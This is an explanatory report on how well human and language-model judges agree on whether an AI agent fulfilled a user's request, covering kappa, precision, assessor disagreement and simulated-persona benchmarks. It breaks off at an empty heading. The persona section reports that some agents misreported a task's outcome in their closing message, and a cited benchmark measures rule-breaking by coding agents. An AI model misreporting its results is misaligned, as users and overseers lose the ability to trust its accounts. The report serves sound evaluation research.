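# How reliably human and language-model judges can tell whether an AI agent did what its user asked

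## What does a judge of fulfilment decide, and how is its reliability measured?

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task for a user over several steps, such as searching a shop's catalogue and recommending a product. Most current agents run on a language model. Companies often tune agents, and the search and recommendation systems they use, on engagement signals, which are records of behaviour such as clicks, views and time spent that stand in for what the user wanted. In an intent audit, a judge instead checks a sample of the agent's actions for fulfilment, meaning whether each action gave the user what the request was for. The judge is either a person or a language model with scoring instructions (a model judge).

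Suppose a user asks a shopping agent for a quiet laptop under $800. The agent returns a popular gaming model at $779, and the user clicks on it and spends two minutes on the page. She may be about to buy it, or she may read in the reviews that the fans are loud under load and leave. The log shows one click and two minutes either way, so a system that learns from clicks will treat both outcomes as successes. A judge who reads the request alongside the product page can at least look up the fan noise.

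### How far clicks track what users wanted

Search users' behaviour is only loosely connected to how satisfied they say they are. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, asked search users to rate AI overviews, the generated summaries that appear above ordinary search results. A standard rule that infers satisfaction from clicks and repeated queries correlated with those ratings at only 0.18 in a commercial search engine's logs and 0.23 in a laboratory study, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Time on page predicted the ratings about as poorly. Spending more than 30 seconds on a result listed below an AI overview can mean that the overview left the question unanswered, or that it answered well and made the user curious about something else, though search engineers have long taken that much time on a page as a good sign.

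Behaviour records are still useful. Removing them from the same study's language-model predictor lowered its correlation with the laboratory ratings from 0.41 to 0.29. So clicks are weak evidence that needs interpreting, and they can't settle the judgement on their own.

*Joint Optimization of Relevance and Engagement in Multi-Task Ranking for E-Commerce* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) reports that product-search ranking at the delivery company DoorDash, when tuned only on engagement, can favour popular or price-anchored items that do not meet the shopper's intent, as in the gaming laptop example. On a scale where 1 means the most relevant items come first, sorting by predicted clicks scored 0.812, and sorting by a predictor trained on relevance labels scored 0.962. The comparison somewhat overstates the second predictor's advantage, because the same language model supplied the labels used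 to train and score it. Relevance and engagement do not always conflict. In a live test, adding relevance to the ranking formula raised purchases by about 1%.

The gap can be wider outside shopping. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter and found that users did not prefer the political tweets that its engagement-based ranking picked for them.

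### What the judge sees and what it returns

At a minimum, the judge gets the request and the result. *PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) describes a production prompt for an Amazon shopping service in India that gives the judge only a search query and a product's details. The model judge writes out its reasoning, answers "Relevant" or "Irrelevant", and picks one of six phrases for its confidence, from "About Even" to "Almost Certain".

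Other judges may also read the trajectory, the full record of what the agent saw and did, if the agent took many steps, and they may get a rubric, a list of separate criteria. Each task in *EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026), a test of shopping agents, has about ten criteria, drawn from the shopper's query, a profile that the agent must look up, and answers that the shopper gives only if the agent asks the right question. Some judges have no request to read. The judge in *LLM-based User-Product Relevance Evaluation for Dynamic Product Advertising* (2026) scores adverts against an intent inferred from the user's history, so errors in that inference carry over to the verdict.

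Some requirements can be checked without a judge. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026) uses an ordinary program to check the budget and the coupon rules, and a model judge to decide whether the items suit the shopper's purpose. In the laptop example, a program can check the $779 price against the $800 limit, but a judge has to decide whether the laptop is quiet.

A judge can give a yes or no, a grade, or a preference between two results. For search results, the grade is often a relevance label from 0 to 3. In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2024), the model judges were given a scale on which 3 means that a passage is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer, while 1 means that it seems related but does not answer it. A preference doesn't show whether either result meets the user's request. If the user asked for a quiet laptop,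 for example, the preferred one may still be loud. For trajectories, auditors distinguish a yes-or-no verdict on whether the user's goal was achieved (the outcome verdict) from a score for how well the agent carried out the steps, whatever the outcome (the process score).

Scoring whole tasks instead of individual criteria can change which model ranks higher. In EComAgentBench, Claude Opus 4.6 got 57.1% of tasks fully right and GPT-5.4 got 47.0%, but GPT-5.4 met a larger share of individual criteria, 81.0% to 76.6%. Opus left more runs unfinished, which may account for part of the reversal.

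The treatment of partial matches matters even more. *Shopping Companion* (Yu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) counts a recommendation as a success only if it meets every stated need, every stored preference and any budget limit, so the gaming laptop fails. A three-line rubric (laptop, price, quiet) would give it two out of three. Amazon tells its judge, in the prompt, to treat partial matches as relevant, so the laptop passes under that rule. In Amazon's human-labelled sample, about 61% of the top four results were relevant if partial matches were excluded and about 93% if they were included. Amazon disguised the published levels, so the gap of about 32 points is more informative than either figure. The same people looked at the same products in both cases, so the gap comes entirely from the definition.

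### Reliability and validity

A judge's verdict is reliable if another judge, or the same judge on another day, would return the same verdict, and valid if it is the verdict the user would give. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) takes these terms from measurement theory and applies them to model judges.

The user, as a first-party judge, is usually the best authority on what she meant, but she is seldom available for audits. Auditors instead use third-party judges, people or models who did not make the request. To test a judge, researchers compare its verdicts with reference labels, the verdicts they treat as correct, which usually come from one or more people. "Valid" in most published work therefore means "agrees with the reference labels". If those labels come from third parties, a judge that repeats their mistakes is counted as correct.

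A judge can be highly consistent and still judge badly. If a user asked for a quiet laptop under $800, a judge that checked only the price would give the same verdict every time, even when the laptop was noisy. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports a milder, real case among 21 model judges. The small model Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 for agreement with itself across repeated runs, the highest of the judges tested for this. But it tended to favour whichever answer appeared in one of the two positions, and it was among the three worst at matching the correct labels on a set of hard questions.

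A judge's verdicts can also be stable because it misses changes that should alter them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, had seven model judges assess whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, then edited the claims. When set to a comparable level of stability, the judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the edits that should have made no difference, but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. The equivalent test for the laptop would be to replace "near-silent fan" with "powerful fan" in the product description and see whether the verdict changes.

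An auditor can compute a judge's internal consistency without reference labels, but the result does not necessarily show how accurate the judge is. Internal consistency measures whether the items on a checklist rank responses alike. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) found that a common measure of it was 0.52 for a model judge's verdicts and also 0.52 for error-free verdicts on the same answers. The figure mostly reflected the set of answers, not the judge's errors.

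### Counting the errors

With reference labels in hand, the simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which judge and reference give the same verdict. It treats all errors alike, which an auditor usually should not do. Four other measures separate them:

- The false positive rate is the share of real failures that the judge passes as successes.
- The false negative rate is the share of real successes that the judge marks as failures.
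- Precision is the share of the judge's passes that are real successes.
- Recall is the share of real successes that the judge passes, so it equals 1 minus the false negative rate.

Zhu's judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, checked short science answers against ten-item checklists and got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong. It accepted a missing item 10.4% of the time and rejected a present one 0.1% of the time. Because the errors were mostly in one direction, an audit that relied on this judge would report too much success, and someone would have to correct the total.

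A judge can also have high recall but low precision. Alaofi and colleagues tested nine language models on search passages, about a third of which human judges had found relevant. With a basic prompt, Command-R+, a 2024 model from the company Cohere, labelled 84% of the passages relevant, with a precision of 0.39. Those figures imply a recall of about 0.99 and a false positive rate of about 76%. The model missed very few relevant passages because it labelled most passages relevant. Its "not relevant" labels were right 98% of the time, so they are much more reliable than its "relevant" labels.

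### Agreement beyond chance

Two judges who both say yes nearly all the time will agree often even if neither looks at the product. Cohen's kappa subtracts that:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two judges agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each gave random verdicts at their own usual rates of yes and no. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

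Suppose two judges rate 100 recommendations and agree on 88 of them, with the 12 disagreements split six each way. If they agree on 85 successes and 3 failures, each judge has passed 91 and failed 9, so chance agreement is 0.91 × 0.91 + 0.09 × 0.09, or about 0.836. Kappa is then (0.88 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836), or about 0.27. If they instead agree on 44 successes and 44 failures, each has passed 50 and failed 50, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is (0.88 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.76.

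The other measures move too. If the second judge is the user and her verdicts are the reference labels, the two cases look like this:

| Measure | 85 successes and 3 failures in common | 44 successes and 44 failures in common |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 88% | 88% |
| Chance agreement | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| False positive rate | 67% (6 of 9) | 12% (6 of 50) |
| False negative rate | 7% (6 of 91) | 12% (6 of 50) |
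| Precision | 93% | 88% |
| Recall | 93% | 88% |

Researchers call the combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox, and they disagree about how seriously to take it. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of rule-breaking by coding agents, the model judge Gemini 3 Flash reached a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on file-reading violations, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two kinds of violation that almost never occurred. The paper attributes the low values to that rarity, since raw agreement stayed high. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for deliberately lopsided samples in favour of two alternatives, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. In one of those samples, people agreed on 49 of 50 items.

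*From Judgments to Issues* (2026) explains that when one category dominates, chance agreement comes close to observed agreement and small changes swing kappa widely. In the first case above, changing two of the shared failures to shared successes lowers kappa from 0.27 to 0.08.

The alternatives to kappa, PABAK and AC1, have problems too. PABAK is twice the percent agreement minus one, so it gives 0.76 in both cases. AC1 gives 0.76 for the balanced case and 0.86 for the lopsided one, the reverse of kappa's ranking. For an audit meant to find failures, kappa's lower score for the lopsided case seems more accurate. The two judges flagged 15 recommendations between them in that case but agreed on only three, so a reader would learn little from either judge about which recommendations had failed.

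Kappa in its basic form compares two judges and treats every mismatch as equally bad. Krippendorff's alpha allows any number of judges, missing ratings and ordered grades. With ordered grades, it can treat a 2 where the reference has a 3 as a smaller disagreement than a 0. The intraclass correlation, used for numerical scores, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items rather than from differences between raters or from noise.

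That last measure also shows how much averaging over raters improves reliability. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, had crowd workers rate film-recommendation dialogues. For the accuracy of the recommendations, a single rating had a reliability of 0.30 and an average of about five had 0.69. A simpler model of the same ratings gave 0.00, which Müller and colleagues attribute to some raters being stricter than others. That explanation is hard to accept in full, because the calculation behind the 0.30 also counts differences between raters against reliability.

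Published agreement figures often need adjustment before they can be compared. Norman and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro matched human preferences 84.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.511. The 84.9% excludes items that people had called a tie, so correcting for chance explains only part of the gap between the two figures. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites agreement of 0.80 with a kappa of 0.59 and attributes the lower kappa to a dominant category. But those figures imply chance agreement of about 0.51, which is roughly what evenly split yes-or-no labels would produce.

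Yu and colleagues report 0.95 agreement between their model judge and the human consensus on shopping recommendations. If half of the recommendations were successes and the disagreements split evenly between wrong passes and wrong failures, kappa would be 0.90. With the same even split but nine in ten successes, kappa would be 0.72, and the judge would be passing a quarter of the failures. Without the share of successes in each sample, a reader can't tell from two judges' agreement rates which judge is better.

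## How often do people agree on whether a request was fulfilled?

People often disagree, even about whether a short text answers a query. Search researchers have measured this disagreement the longest, because they compare search engines on test collections. These are fixed sets of documents and queries with relevance labels from human assessors. Many come from TREC, an evaluation programme run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Usually one assessor judges all the documents for a query, so the labels depend on which assessor got the query.

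*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) is the standard test of how much such disagreement matters. Voorhees compared the original TREC assessors with others who judged the same documents again as relevant or not. The judgements they had in common made up between a third and two-fifths of the total. She then built many alternative sets of labels by choosing a different assessor for each query, and ranked the competing search systems under each set. The rankings barely changed. Their average Kendall's tau, which is 1 for two identical orders and −1 for exactly opposite ones, was 0.89, meaning that about 5 or 6 in every 100 pairs of systems changed places.

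The older TREC queries came with a description of what the searcher wanted. In many newer collections, assessors see only the query, and they choose among four grades instead of two. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) repeated Voorhees's test under these conditions in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, using the 43 queries of TREC Deep Learning 2019, a popular collection of web queries and short passages. Eight search researchers, two per query, relabelled every passage that the original assessors had found at least slightly relevant and a sample of the rest. They did not see the original grades.

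Parry and colleagues measured agreement among the original assessor and the two new ones with a version of kappa for more than two judges. It was between 0.17 and 0.28 on four grades, and between 0.31 and 0.44 when they merged the grades into relevant and not relevant. Overlap on two grades was 0.45 to 0.48, compared with 0.36 for Voorhees's assessors, also on two grades, so people seem to agree about as well as they did 25 years ago. Parry and colleagues compare Voorhees's 0.36 with a lower overlap of their own, 0.15, but that figure is for four grades. The ranking of systems was again stable, with a tau of 0.897.

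Large disagreements are common too. In *NormasTCU* (2026), a Brazilian Portuguese search collection, four annotators graded query-document pairs on a three-point scale. They gave both the lowest and the highest grade to 18% of the 812 pairs, and grades one step apart to another 28%.

Disagreement also limits how high a score can go and still be meaningful. Parry and colleagues turned their annotators' grades into a ranking of the passages, like one a search engine would produce, and scored it against the original labels. They used nDCG@10, which rewards putting the highest-graded passages at the top of the first ten results and equals 1 for a perfect order. The human ranking scored about 0.81, with a margin of about 0.05 either way. The best search systems already score 0.78 to 0.80, so a system that scores well above 0.81 may only have learned the original assessors' preferences. The 0.81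 figure is specific to this collection, but a model judge tested against one person's verdicts faces the same kind of limit.

### Why rankings survive and failure counts don't

Suppose agent A fails 50 of 1,000 requests and agent B fails 100 of 1,000, and a judge gets a random 10% of its verdicts wrong for each agent. The judge flags 140 failures for agent A, of which 45 are real and 95 are successes. For agent B it flags 180, of which 90 are real and 90 are successes. It still ranks A ahead of B, because its error rate is the same for both agents and chance variation largely evens out over so many requests. But its failure count for agent A is almost three times the true number, and about two-thirds of the runs it flags for that agent did what the user asked.

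This judge would be adequate for an audit that only had to choose between two agents, but not for one that has to report how often an agent fails or give engineers a list of failures to fix. NIST has similarly warned search researchers, in a presentation on evaluation, that absolute scores change with the assessor even though comparative results almost always stay the same. In the 2019 collection, the new labels generally lowered the systems' scores but didn't change their order.

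The ranking of search systems doesn't always stay the same, either. Parry and colleagues found that systems built on large language models changed rank the most under the new labels, and some that used GPT-4o to reorder the results of a simple keyword search dropped significantly. Adding more queries does not cancel out disagreement that affects one kind of system more than another.

Careless assessors can also change how systems are ranked. For *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments*, Sakai, Tao and colleagues wrote 50 web queries, judged the results themselves, and had professional labellers and students paid by the hour judge the same pages. The professionals spent about 41 seconds on a page and the students about 21. The researchers then ranked 18 search systems by nDCG on half of the queries. The professionals' labels gave an order close to the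 one from the researchers' own labels, with a tau of 0.74, while the students' labels gave a tau of 0.49. Across four scoring measures, tau ranged from 0.25 to 0.80.

On individual pages, the professionals' average kappa with the query writers was 0.53 and the students' was 0.44, a difference small enough to be chance. An evaluator who looked only at these figures would have had little warning that several of the students' system rankings were too weakly related to the query writers' to rely on. The professionals' rankings were closer to the query writers', but with only 18 systems the tau values are also uncertain, so that lead may be partly luck.

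### When the same person judges twice

Some of the disagreement between people arises because each person judges inconsistently. Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson (2011) measured this inconsistency using existing labels in *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements*. TREC collections contain many near-identical documents, such as mirrored web pages and repeated news stories, and the same assessor had often judged both copies for the same query. Among pairs with at least one copy marked relevant, assessors contradicted themselves 15% to 19% of the time when the choice was relevant or not. In the largest collection, the rate rose to 24% with three grades of relevance.

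A few of those contradictions may be reasonable, since some of the news stories were updates of earlier ones. But Scholer and colleagues checked samples by hand and found that only about 3% of the pairs were not duplicates. In the two web collections, about a quarter of the queries with enough duplicates to analyse had far more contradictions than chance would explain.

Sakai and colleagues rechecked 218 pages that they had marked as not relevant but that both outside groups had marked as relevant, with at least one group choosing the top grade. They changed their minds about 102 of them, or 47%. Many of their notes on the pages they now rated highly relevant amounted to "I don't know why I missed this".

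The 47% figure does not apply to all of their original rejections, because they rechecked only the most suspicious ones. They also knew that other people had called these pages relevant, and they had about 10 pages per query to consider instead of about 207. Any of this could have made them more careful or more willing to defer to the others. Individual rates varied a lot, with one person reversing 2 of 15 labels and another 27 of 34. Even so, these search-evaluation specialists, judging answers to their own queries, missed pages that they later considered plainly relevant.

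### Ratings of recommendations

Recommendations are harder to judge than search results because they depend partly on taste. Müller and colleagues recruited 124 crowd workers to read 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. The workers were told to take the point of view of the person looking for a film and rate each conversation on 18 scales, from accuracy to rapport. The researchers included attention checks and nonsensical conversations, and removed only seven workers for failing checks or answering implausibly fast, so carelessness probably isn't the main reason for the results.

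Accuracy, with its reliability of 0.30 for one worker and 0.69 for an average of about five, was already one of the two best scales. Satisfaction did equally well, but for how human the recommender seemed the figures were only 0.12 and 0.41. The gain from averaging follows a simple formula. If one rating has reliability r, the average of k ratings has

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r at 0.30, it takes seven workers to reach a reliability of 0.75, the level above which Müller and colleagues call reliability good, and 21 to reach 0.90. With r at 0.12, it takes 22 workers just to reach 0.75. An auditor can therefore raise reliability by hiring more raters, but for the vaguer qualities this soon becomes prohibitively expensive.

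A different handful of workers rated each conversation, so a conversation could get a low score simply because its raters were strict. Müller and colleagues argue that the workers agreed better on which conversations were good than on what marks to give them. That may be right, but the workers' agreement on order was also weak, with a Krippendorff's alpha, calculated on ordered grades, of only 0.28 for accuracy.

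Many of the scales also measured much the same thing, with 13 of the 18 falling into three tightly correlated groups. One group consisted of satisfaction, trust, intention to use and intention to purchase, while another included accuracy, usefulness, ease of use and transparency. Müller and colleagues call this a halo effect, in which workers formed a general impression of the conversation and marked most of the scales to match. In an audit, a high accuracy score may therefore mostly reflect a pleasant conversation, and adding scales to the form adds little independent evidence. A general impression should have less influence on the answer to a factual question, such as whether the film is a comedy when the user asked for one.

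### Verdicts on web agents

A person judging an agent's run has to follow many steps and screenshots, and the decisive detail may be visible in only one of them. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) present CUAVerifierBench, a dataset of human verdicts on such runs. One part covers 106 trajectories from Fara-7B, a small web-browsing model, on tasks such as finding the cheapest used car that meets certain conditions. Outside annotators, usually two per trajectory, first practised on ten examples with known answers. They then saw the task, a rubric without scores and the trajectory, and decided whether the agent had achieved the user's goal.

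On 103 tasks with two annotators, the pairs agreed on the outcome 79.6% of the time (kappa 0.57). They agreed less about whether the agent carried out the steps well, with a kappa of 0.45 for a yes-or-no verdict and 0.36 when the researchers converted the annotators' rubric scores into yes or no. That fits the search results, where people also agreed less when they had to make finer distinctions.

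In a second stage, the annotators saw the verdict, scores and reasoning of a model judge, the Universal Verifier, and said whether they agreed. They changed 34 of their roughly 205 outcome verdicts. Of these changes, 33 were towards the model's verdict, and 31 of those 33 were from success to failure.

Seeing the model's reasoning barely improved the two annotators' agreement with each other. Raw agreement rose to 82.5%, or three fewer disagreements out of 103, while kappa fell to 0.53. The fall is mostly the kappa paradox again. The published figures imply that annotators passed about 39% of runs before they saw the reasoning and about 25% afterwards. Because they failed more runs, the agreement expected by chance rose from about 0.53 to 0.63, and the gain in raw agreement was too small to offset this.

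Rosset and colleagues interpret the changes as corrections, made because the model pointed out failures that people had missed. One annotator's comments support this interpretation. In one task, the agent had found a list of Brooklyn neighbourhood maps but never gave it to the user. In another, it had set all the right filters for a used Porsche but overlooked a cheaper listing visible on the page. The annotator had first passed both runs because the work looked methodical, but anyone can check mistakes like these against the screenshots.

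However, the experiment can't rule out anchoring, the tendency to drift towards an opinion because one has just read it. No group of annotators rechecked the tasks without the model's verdict, so it is unclear how many errors people catch simply by checking again. The experiment also didn't show anyone a deliberately wrong verdict with plausible reasoning, which would have tested how easily people follow a bad one. The annotators didn't defer completely, since their combined verdicts still differed from the model's on about 9% of tasks. Some of the 31 reversals were surely corrections, but the data do not show how many.

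The model judge's kappa with the annotators was 0.39 for the verdicts they gave before seeing its reasoning and 0.63 for those they gave after. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the model agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, but their main comparison, which gives 0.58 averaged over three runs, uses the verdicts people gave after reading the model's argument. Against the annotators' independent verdicts, the model did clearly worse than the 0.57 they managed with each other. An auditor who uses a model to help human judges should record their verdicts before they see its output, and test the model against those verdicts as well.

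Agreement within one team is also weak evidence that another team would agree. In AgentRewardBench, an earlier benchmark, human annotators agreed with each other 89.3% of the time. Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 trajectories that those annotators had labelled successful and, under their own guidelines, judged 8 to be failures. In one of the 8, the task was to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent chose one showing a phone screenshot.

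Rosset and colleagues call this a false positive rate of 0.27. This report calls it a precision of 73%, because all 30 cases were passes and the number of real failures in the benchmark is unknown. With so few cases, the true share of rejected successes could plausibly be between about 14% and 44%. A single expert checked only successes, so the check could only lower the benchmark's success rate. Even 14% would be a large correction to labels that other researchers use as ground truth.

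### Which causes training and pooling can fix

When judges miss evidence, pooling their verdicts can help or hurt, depending on how hard the evidence is to see. Suppose each annotator has a 40% chance of noticing that the agent overlooked a cheaper listing. A majority vote of three will catch the mistake only 35% of the time, less often than one annotator alone. Sending a run for review after a single objection will catch it 78% of the time but raise more false alarms. Practice on examples evidently wasn't enough for the CUAVerifierBench annotators. Requiring judges to point to the screenshot that supports each part of the verdict would probably help more, since the annotator quoted above admitted to filling gaps with what was likely to be true.

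Training works better on differences in strictness. Judges can practise on the same examples and follow written rules for borderline cases. Under Rosset and colleagues' guidelines, for instance, an agent can round $5.95 to $6 and still pass, but it fails if it buys a warranty nobody asked for. Pooling ratings balances strict judges against lenient ones, especially if everyone rates some of the same items so that the auditor can adjust for each judge's strictness. Neither training nor pooling shows how strict the rules should be. AgentRewardBench's annotators, for example, agreed well with each other but passed runs that another team's rules would fail.

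Standards can also drift over a long session. In three of the five sets of TREC labels that Scholer and colleagues examined, duplicate documents that an assessor judged inconsistently were significantly further apart in the judging order than those judged consistently. In one set, the average gap was 133 documents for the inconsistent duplicates and 32 for the consistent ones. An auditor can give each judge the items in a different order, so that drift affects different items for different judges and pooling their judgments can average it out. The auditor can also include a few duplicates, as Scholer and colleagues suggest, to measure how inconsistent each judge is.

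Disagreement is hardest to fix when people interpret the request differently. For the query "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", one of Parry and colleagues' annotators imagined someone who wanted to know how a speech disorder would affect a sibling. The other annotator, who rejected nearly every passage, imagined a reader with medical knowledge who needed only the specific types linked to cerebral palsy. Their agreement on that query was close to chance. Both interpretations are reasonable, and more careful work by either annotator would not have made them agree.

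Training judges to adopt one reading of the request makes verdicts more consistent, as does a majority vote, which settles on the most common reading. But if the searcher was the worried sibling, a panel trained to think like doctors would agree with one another and still reject the passages she needed.

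## Do outside judges agree with the user, especially about recommendations?

The user who typed the dysarthria query could have settled the annotators' disagreement by saying who the information was for. Users know things that their requests leave out, such as what they need the result for and what they have already tried. The shopper who wants a quiet laptop knows whether she will use it in a library or next to a sleeping baby, and how loud her old one was. A third-party judge has to guess these facts, and practice at judging doesn't supply them.

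Recommendations are even harder to judge, because often the user has made no request. Fabbri, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge* that a search query states what the user is looking for, while a podcast app has to infer it from past behaviour. Listening is as ambiguous as clicking, since someone who stops an episode after ten minutes may have disliked it or been distracted.

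Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008), in *Relevance assessment*, tested how much the requester's own knowledge matters by comparing three groups of people who judged documents for the same search topics. "Gold" judges had written the topics and were experts in the task behind them, "silver" judges were experts who had not written the topics, and "bronze" judges were not experts and had not written the topics. Agreement between the groups was low, and the scores and rankings of search systems shifted by small but consistent amounts depending on which group had judged. Ignorance of the subject can't explain the differences between the silver and gold judges, since both groups were experts, but some of those differences must be the ordinary disagreement that any two assessors show.

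The paper's two published abstracts differ on how far outsiders can stand in for the author. The one on Microsoft's site describes test collections as "not completely robust" to such changes of judge and says bronze judges may be unable to replace experts. The one in NIST's record (Soboroff, Bailey and colleagues, 2008) describes them as "somewhat robust" and says bronze judges can be used with some caution. Both state a preference for gold judges.

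### Users and outsiders rating the same conversations

A more direct test is to have users and outsiders rate the same result. Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution*, did this with an assistant that guided Alexa users through recipes and DIY projects. They took 100 conversations that users had rated from 1 to 5, with 20 at each rating, and asked three annotators to rate the transcripts from the user's point of view. For the comparison, they counted ratings of 1 and 2 as negative and 3 to 5 as positive.

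The annotators agreed with one another 80% of the time (kappa 0.59) but with the users only 61% of the time (kappa 0.22). By that definition, 60 of the 100 users were positive, so a judge who called every conversation a success would have agreed with the users 60% of the time.

Ferreira and colleagues attribute the gap to the annotators' stricter standards, because the annotators' average rating was 2.7 and the users' was 3.4. But the 3.4 is the average for all of the roughly 5,000 rated conversations. In the sample of 100, which had equal numbers at each rating, the users' average was exactly 3.0, so the difference was 0.3 rather than 0.7. Uniform strictness would also leave the order of the conversations unchanged, but the annotators' rankings had a correlation of 0.70 with one another and only 0.24 with the users'. Part of that low correlation must come from the users, who were mostly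 different people with different ideas of what deserves a 4. The annotators may also have rated how well the assistant conversed, when the user cared more about whether the instructions worked in the kitchen.

Outside judges are sometimes more lenient than users. In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (Chu, Ai and colleagues, 2024), 51 people at a university brought their own questions to human helpers who played the part of a search engine. The users rated each conversation from 0 to 4, and outside annotators in groups of three then rated conversations from the same set. The user's and annotators' ratings differed by at least two points in 33 conversations, and the user's rating was lower in 29 of them. Eight of these users had found the answers too short, three had found them too long, and two complained that the helper was slow. Because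 these annotators were often more lenient than users, while the Alexa annotators were harsher, an auditor can't correct outsiders' ratings by a fixed amount.

Discussion didn't bring the annotators much closer to the users. The annotators first reconsidered the conversations they disagreed about, then saw one another's grades, and finally met to talk them through. With the top two grades merged, their kappa with one another rose from 0.12 to 0.99, while their agreement with the users rose only from 62% to 63%. Those percentages seem to cover only the harder conversations, because elsewhere in the paper users agreed with a unanimous first verdict 91% of the time and with a two-to-one majority 68% of the time.

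Chu and colleagues also tried to predict which of two conversations the same user had preferred. The outside annotators' first overall grades picked the right one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The user's own grades for the individual replies picked it at least 86% of the time, partly because the same person gave the grades and the preference in one sitting. A model that combined outsiders' grades for the replies with a record of when the user carried on or stopped reached 70%, so the user's behaviour added a little information that the outsiders' grades lacked.

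A language model's scores can sometimes match the user's better than human outsiders' scores do. In Svikhnushina and Pu (2024), *Online vs Offline*, outside readers scored conversations with older chatbots, and their scores correlated at 0.32 with those of the users who had held the conversations. GPT-4's scores correlated at 0.58. The readers barely agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.11 at best), so GPT-4's lead probably reflects their noisy ratings more than any special ability of the model. The users were also acting out emotional situations assigned by the researchers, so they had few private reasons that an outsider could miss.

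### When the requester is a simulated persona

Recruiting users with real needs is slow, so some researchers simulate them. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) took 74 web tasks with checkable requirements and had a language model, GPT-5.6-terra, play 44 different people. Each persona rewrote a task in its own words and answered the agent's questions. The agent saw only those messages. A checker then scored the result against the original task, and the persona rated its satisfaction from 1 to 5.

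The "user" in this benchmark is therefore a model that is given a persona and the original task. Li and colleagues say its ratings cannot replace feedback from real people. The design is still informative because it scores the original task separately from the persona's version of the request.

The two scores often differed. Agents met every requirement in 646 of the persona runs, but the personas gave the top rating in only 62.7% of those 646 runs and a 3 or lower in 25.9%. When agents fully completed the original instructions, the figures were 84.1% and 9.5%. Personas also sometimes gave high ratings to runs that the checker failed. In one hiring task, an elderly persona asked the agent to confirm a fixed price before sending anything. The agent stopped before sending the offer, which the checker recorded as a failure but the persona rated 5 out of 5.

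However, the personas were poor judges of what the agent had actually done. In 800 failed runs on tasks such as sending an email or booking a stay, they believed 56% of the time that the agent had finished the job, judging when it delivered its answer. That fell to 27% once they saw what had changed on the website. Some of the 56% is reasonable, since it includes runs where the agent stopped because the persona had told it to. In other runs, the agent misreported the outcome in its closing message. Real users may check more or less carefully than these personas, but they face the same difficulty. They know best what they wanted, but may be no better able than anyone else to see whether it happened. Auditors should show users the evidence before asking them whether the agent did what they asked.

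### Judges that read a profile or a history

A recommendation comes without a request, so a model needs something else to judge it against. In the Spotify system that Fabbri and colleagues describe, GPT-4.1 reads the titles, descriptions, topics and transcripts of what a person has listened to over 90 days. It then writes a short profile of the listener's interests and habits, such as that she finishes episodes about space technology and prefers expert interviews to banter. Next, the model reads the profile alongside the details of a recommended episode, writes out its reasoning, and decides whether the episode suits her. It can also compare two lists of episodes and pick the better one.

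Fabbri and colleagues compared this judge with 47 people, who rated episodes recommended to them personally. Each person saw three episodes from each of two recommenders without knowing which was which, and they gave 277 ratings in total. The judge agreed with the listener on 75% of episodes. In another 17%, it approved an episode that the listener had not, and in the remaining 8% or so, it rejected one that the listener had approved.

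The 75% is less impressive than it looks. The paper also reports an area under the ROC curve of 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If that figure comes from the judge's yes-or-no verdicts, and listeners liked most of what they saw, then listeners approved about 72% of the episodes, and a judge that approved everything would have matched them that often. This judge had a false positive rate of about 60%, meaning it approved about 60% of the episodes that listeners didn't. In a separate test in the paper, its accuracy was lower, at 51% when the profile drew on 5 episodes and 59% when it drew on 20.

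For whole lists, the judge chose the same recommender as the listener in 30 of 47 cases, compared with 21 for a simple measure of text similarity. With the raw listening history instead of the profile, the judge agreed with the listener in 28 cases, so the profile left out little that the judge could have used.

Listeners' comments help to explain the errors. Some said their profile left out favourite hosts or focused too much on what they had played recently. Others had chosen for reasons such as familiarity with a show or a wish for variety. However well a judge reasons, it can't recover information missing from the profile. The listeners saw only a description and could play an audio segment, so their ratings show what they expected to like rather than whether the recommendations satisfied them.

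#### Making the judge stricter

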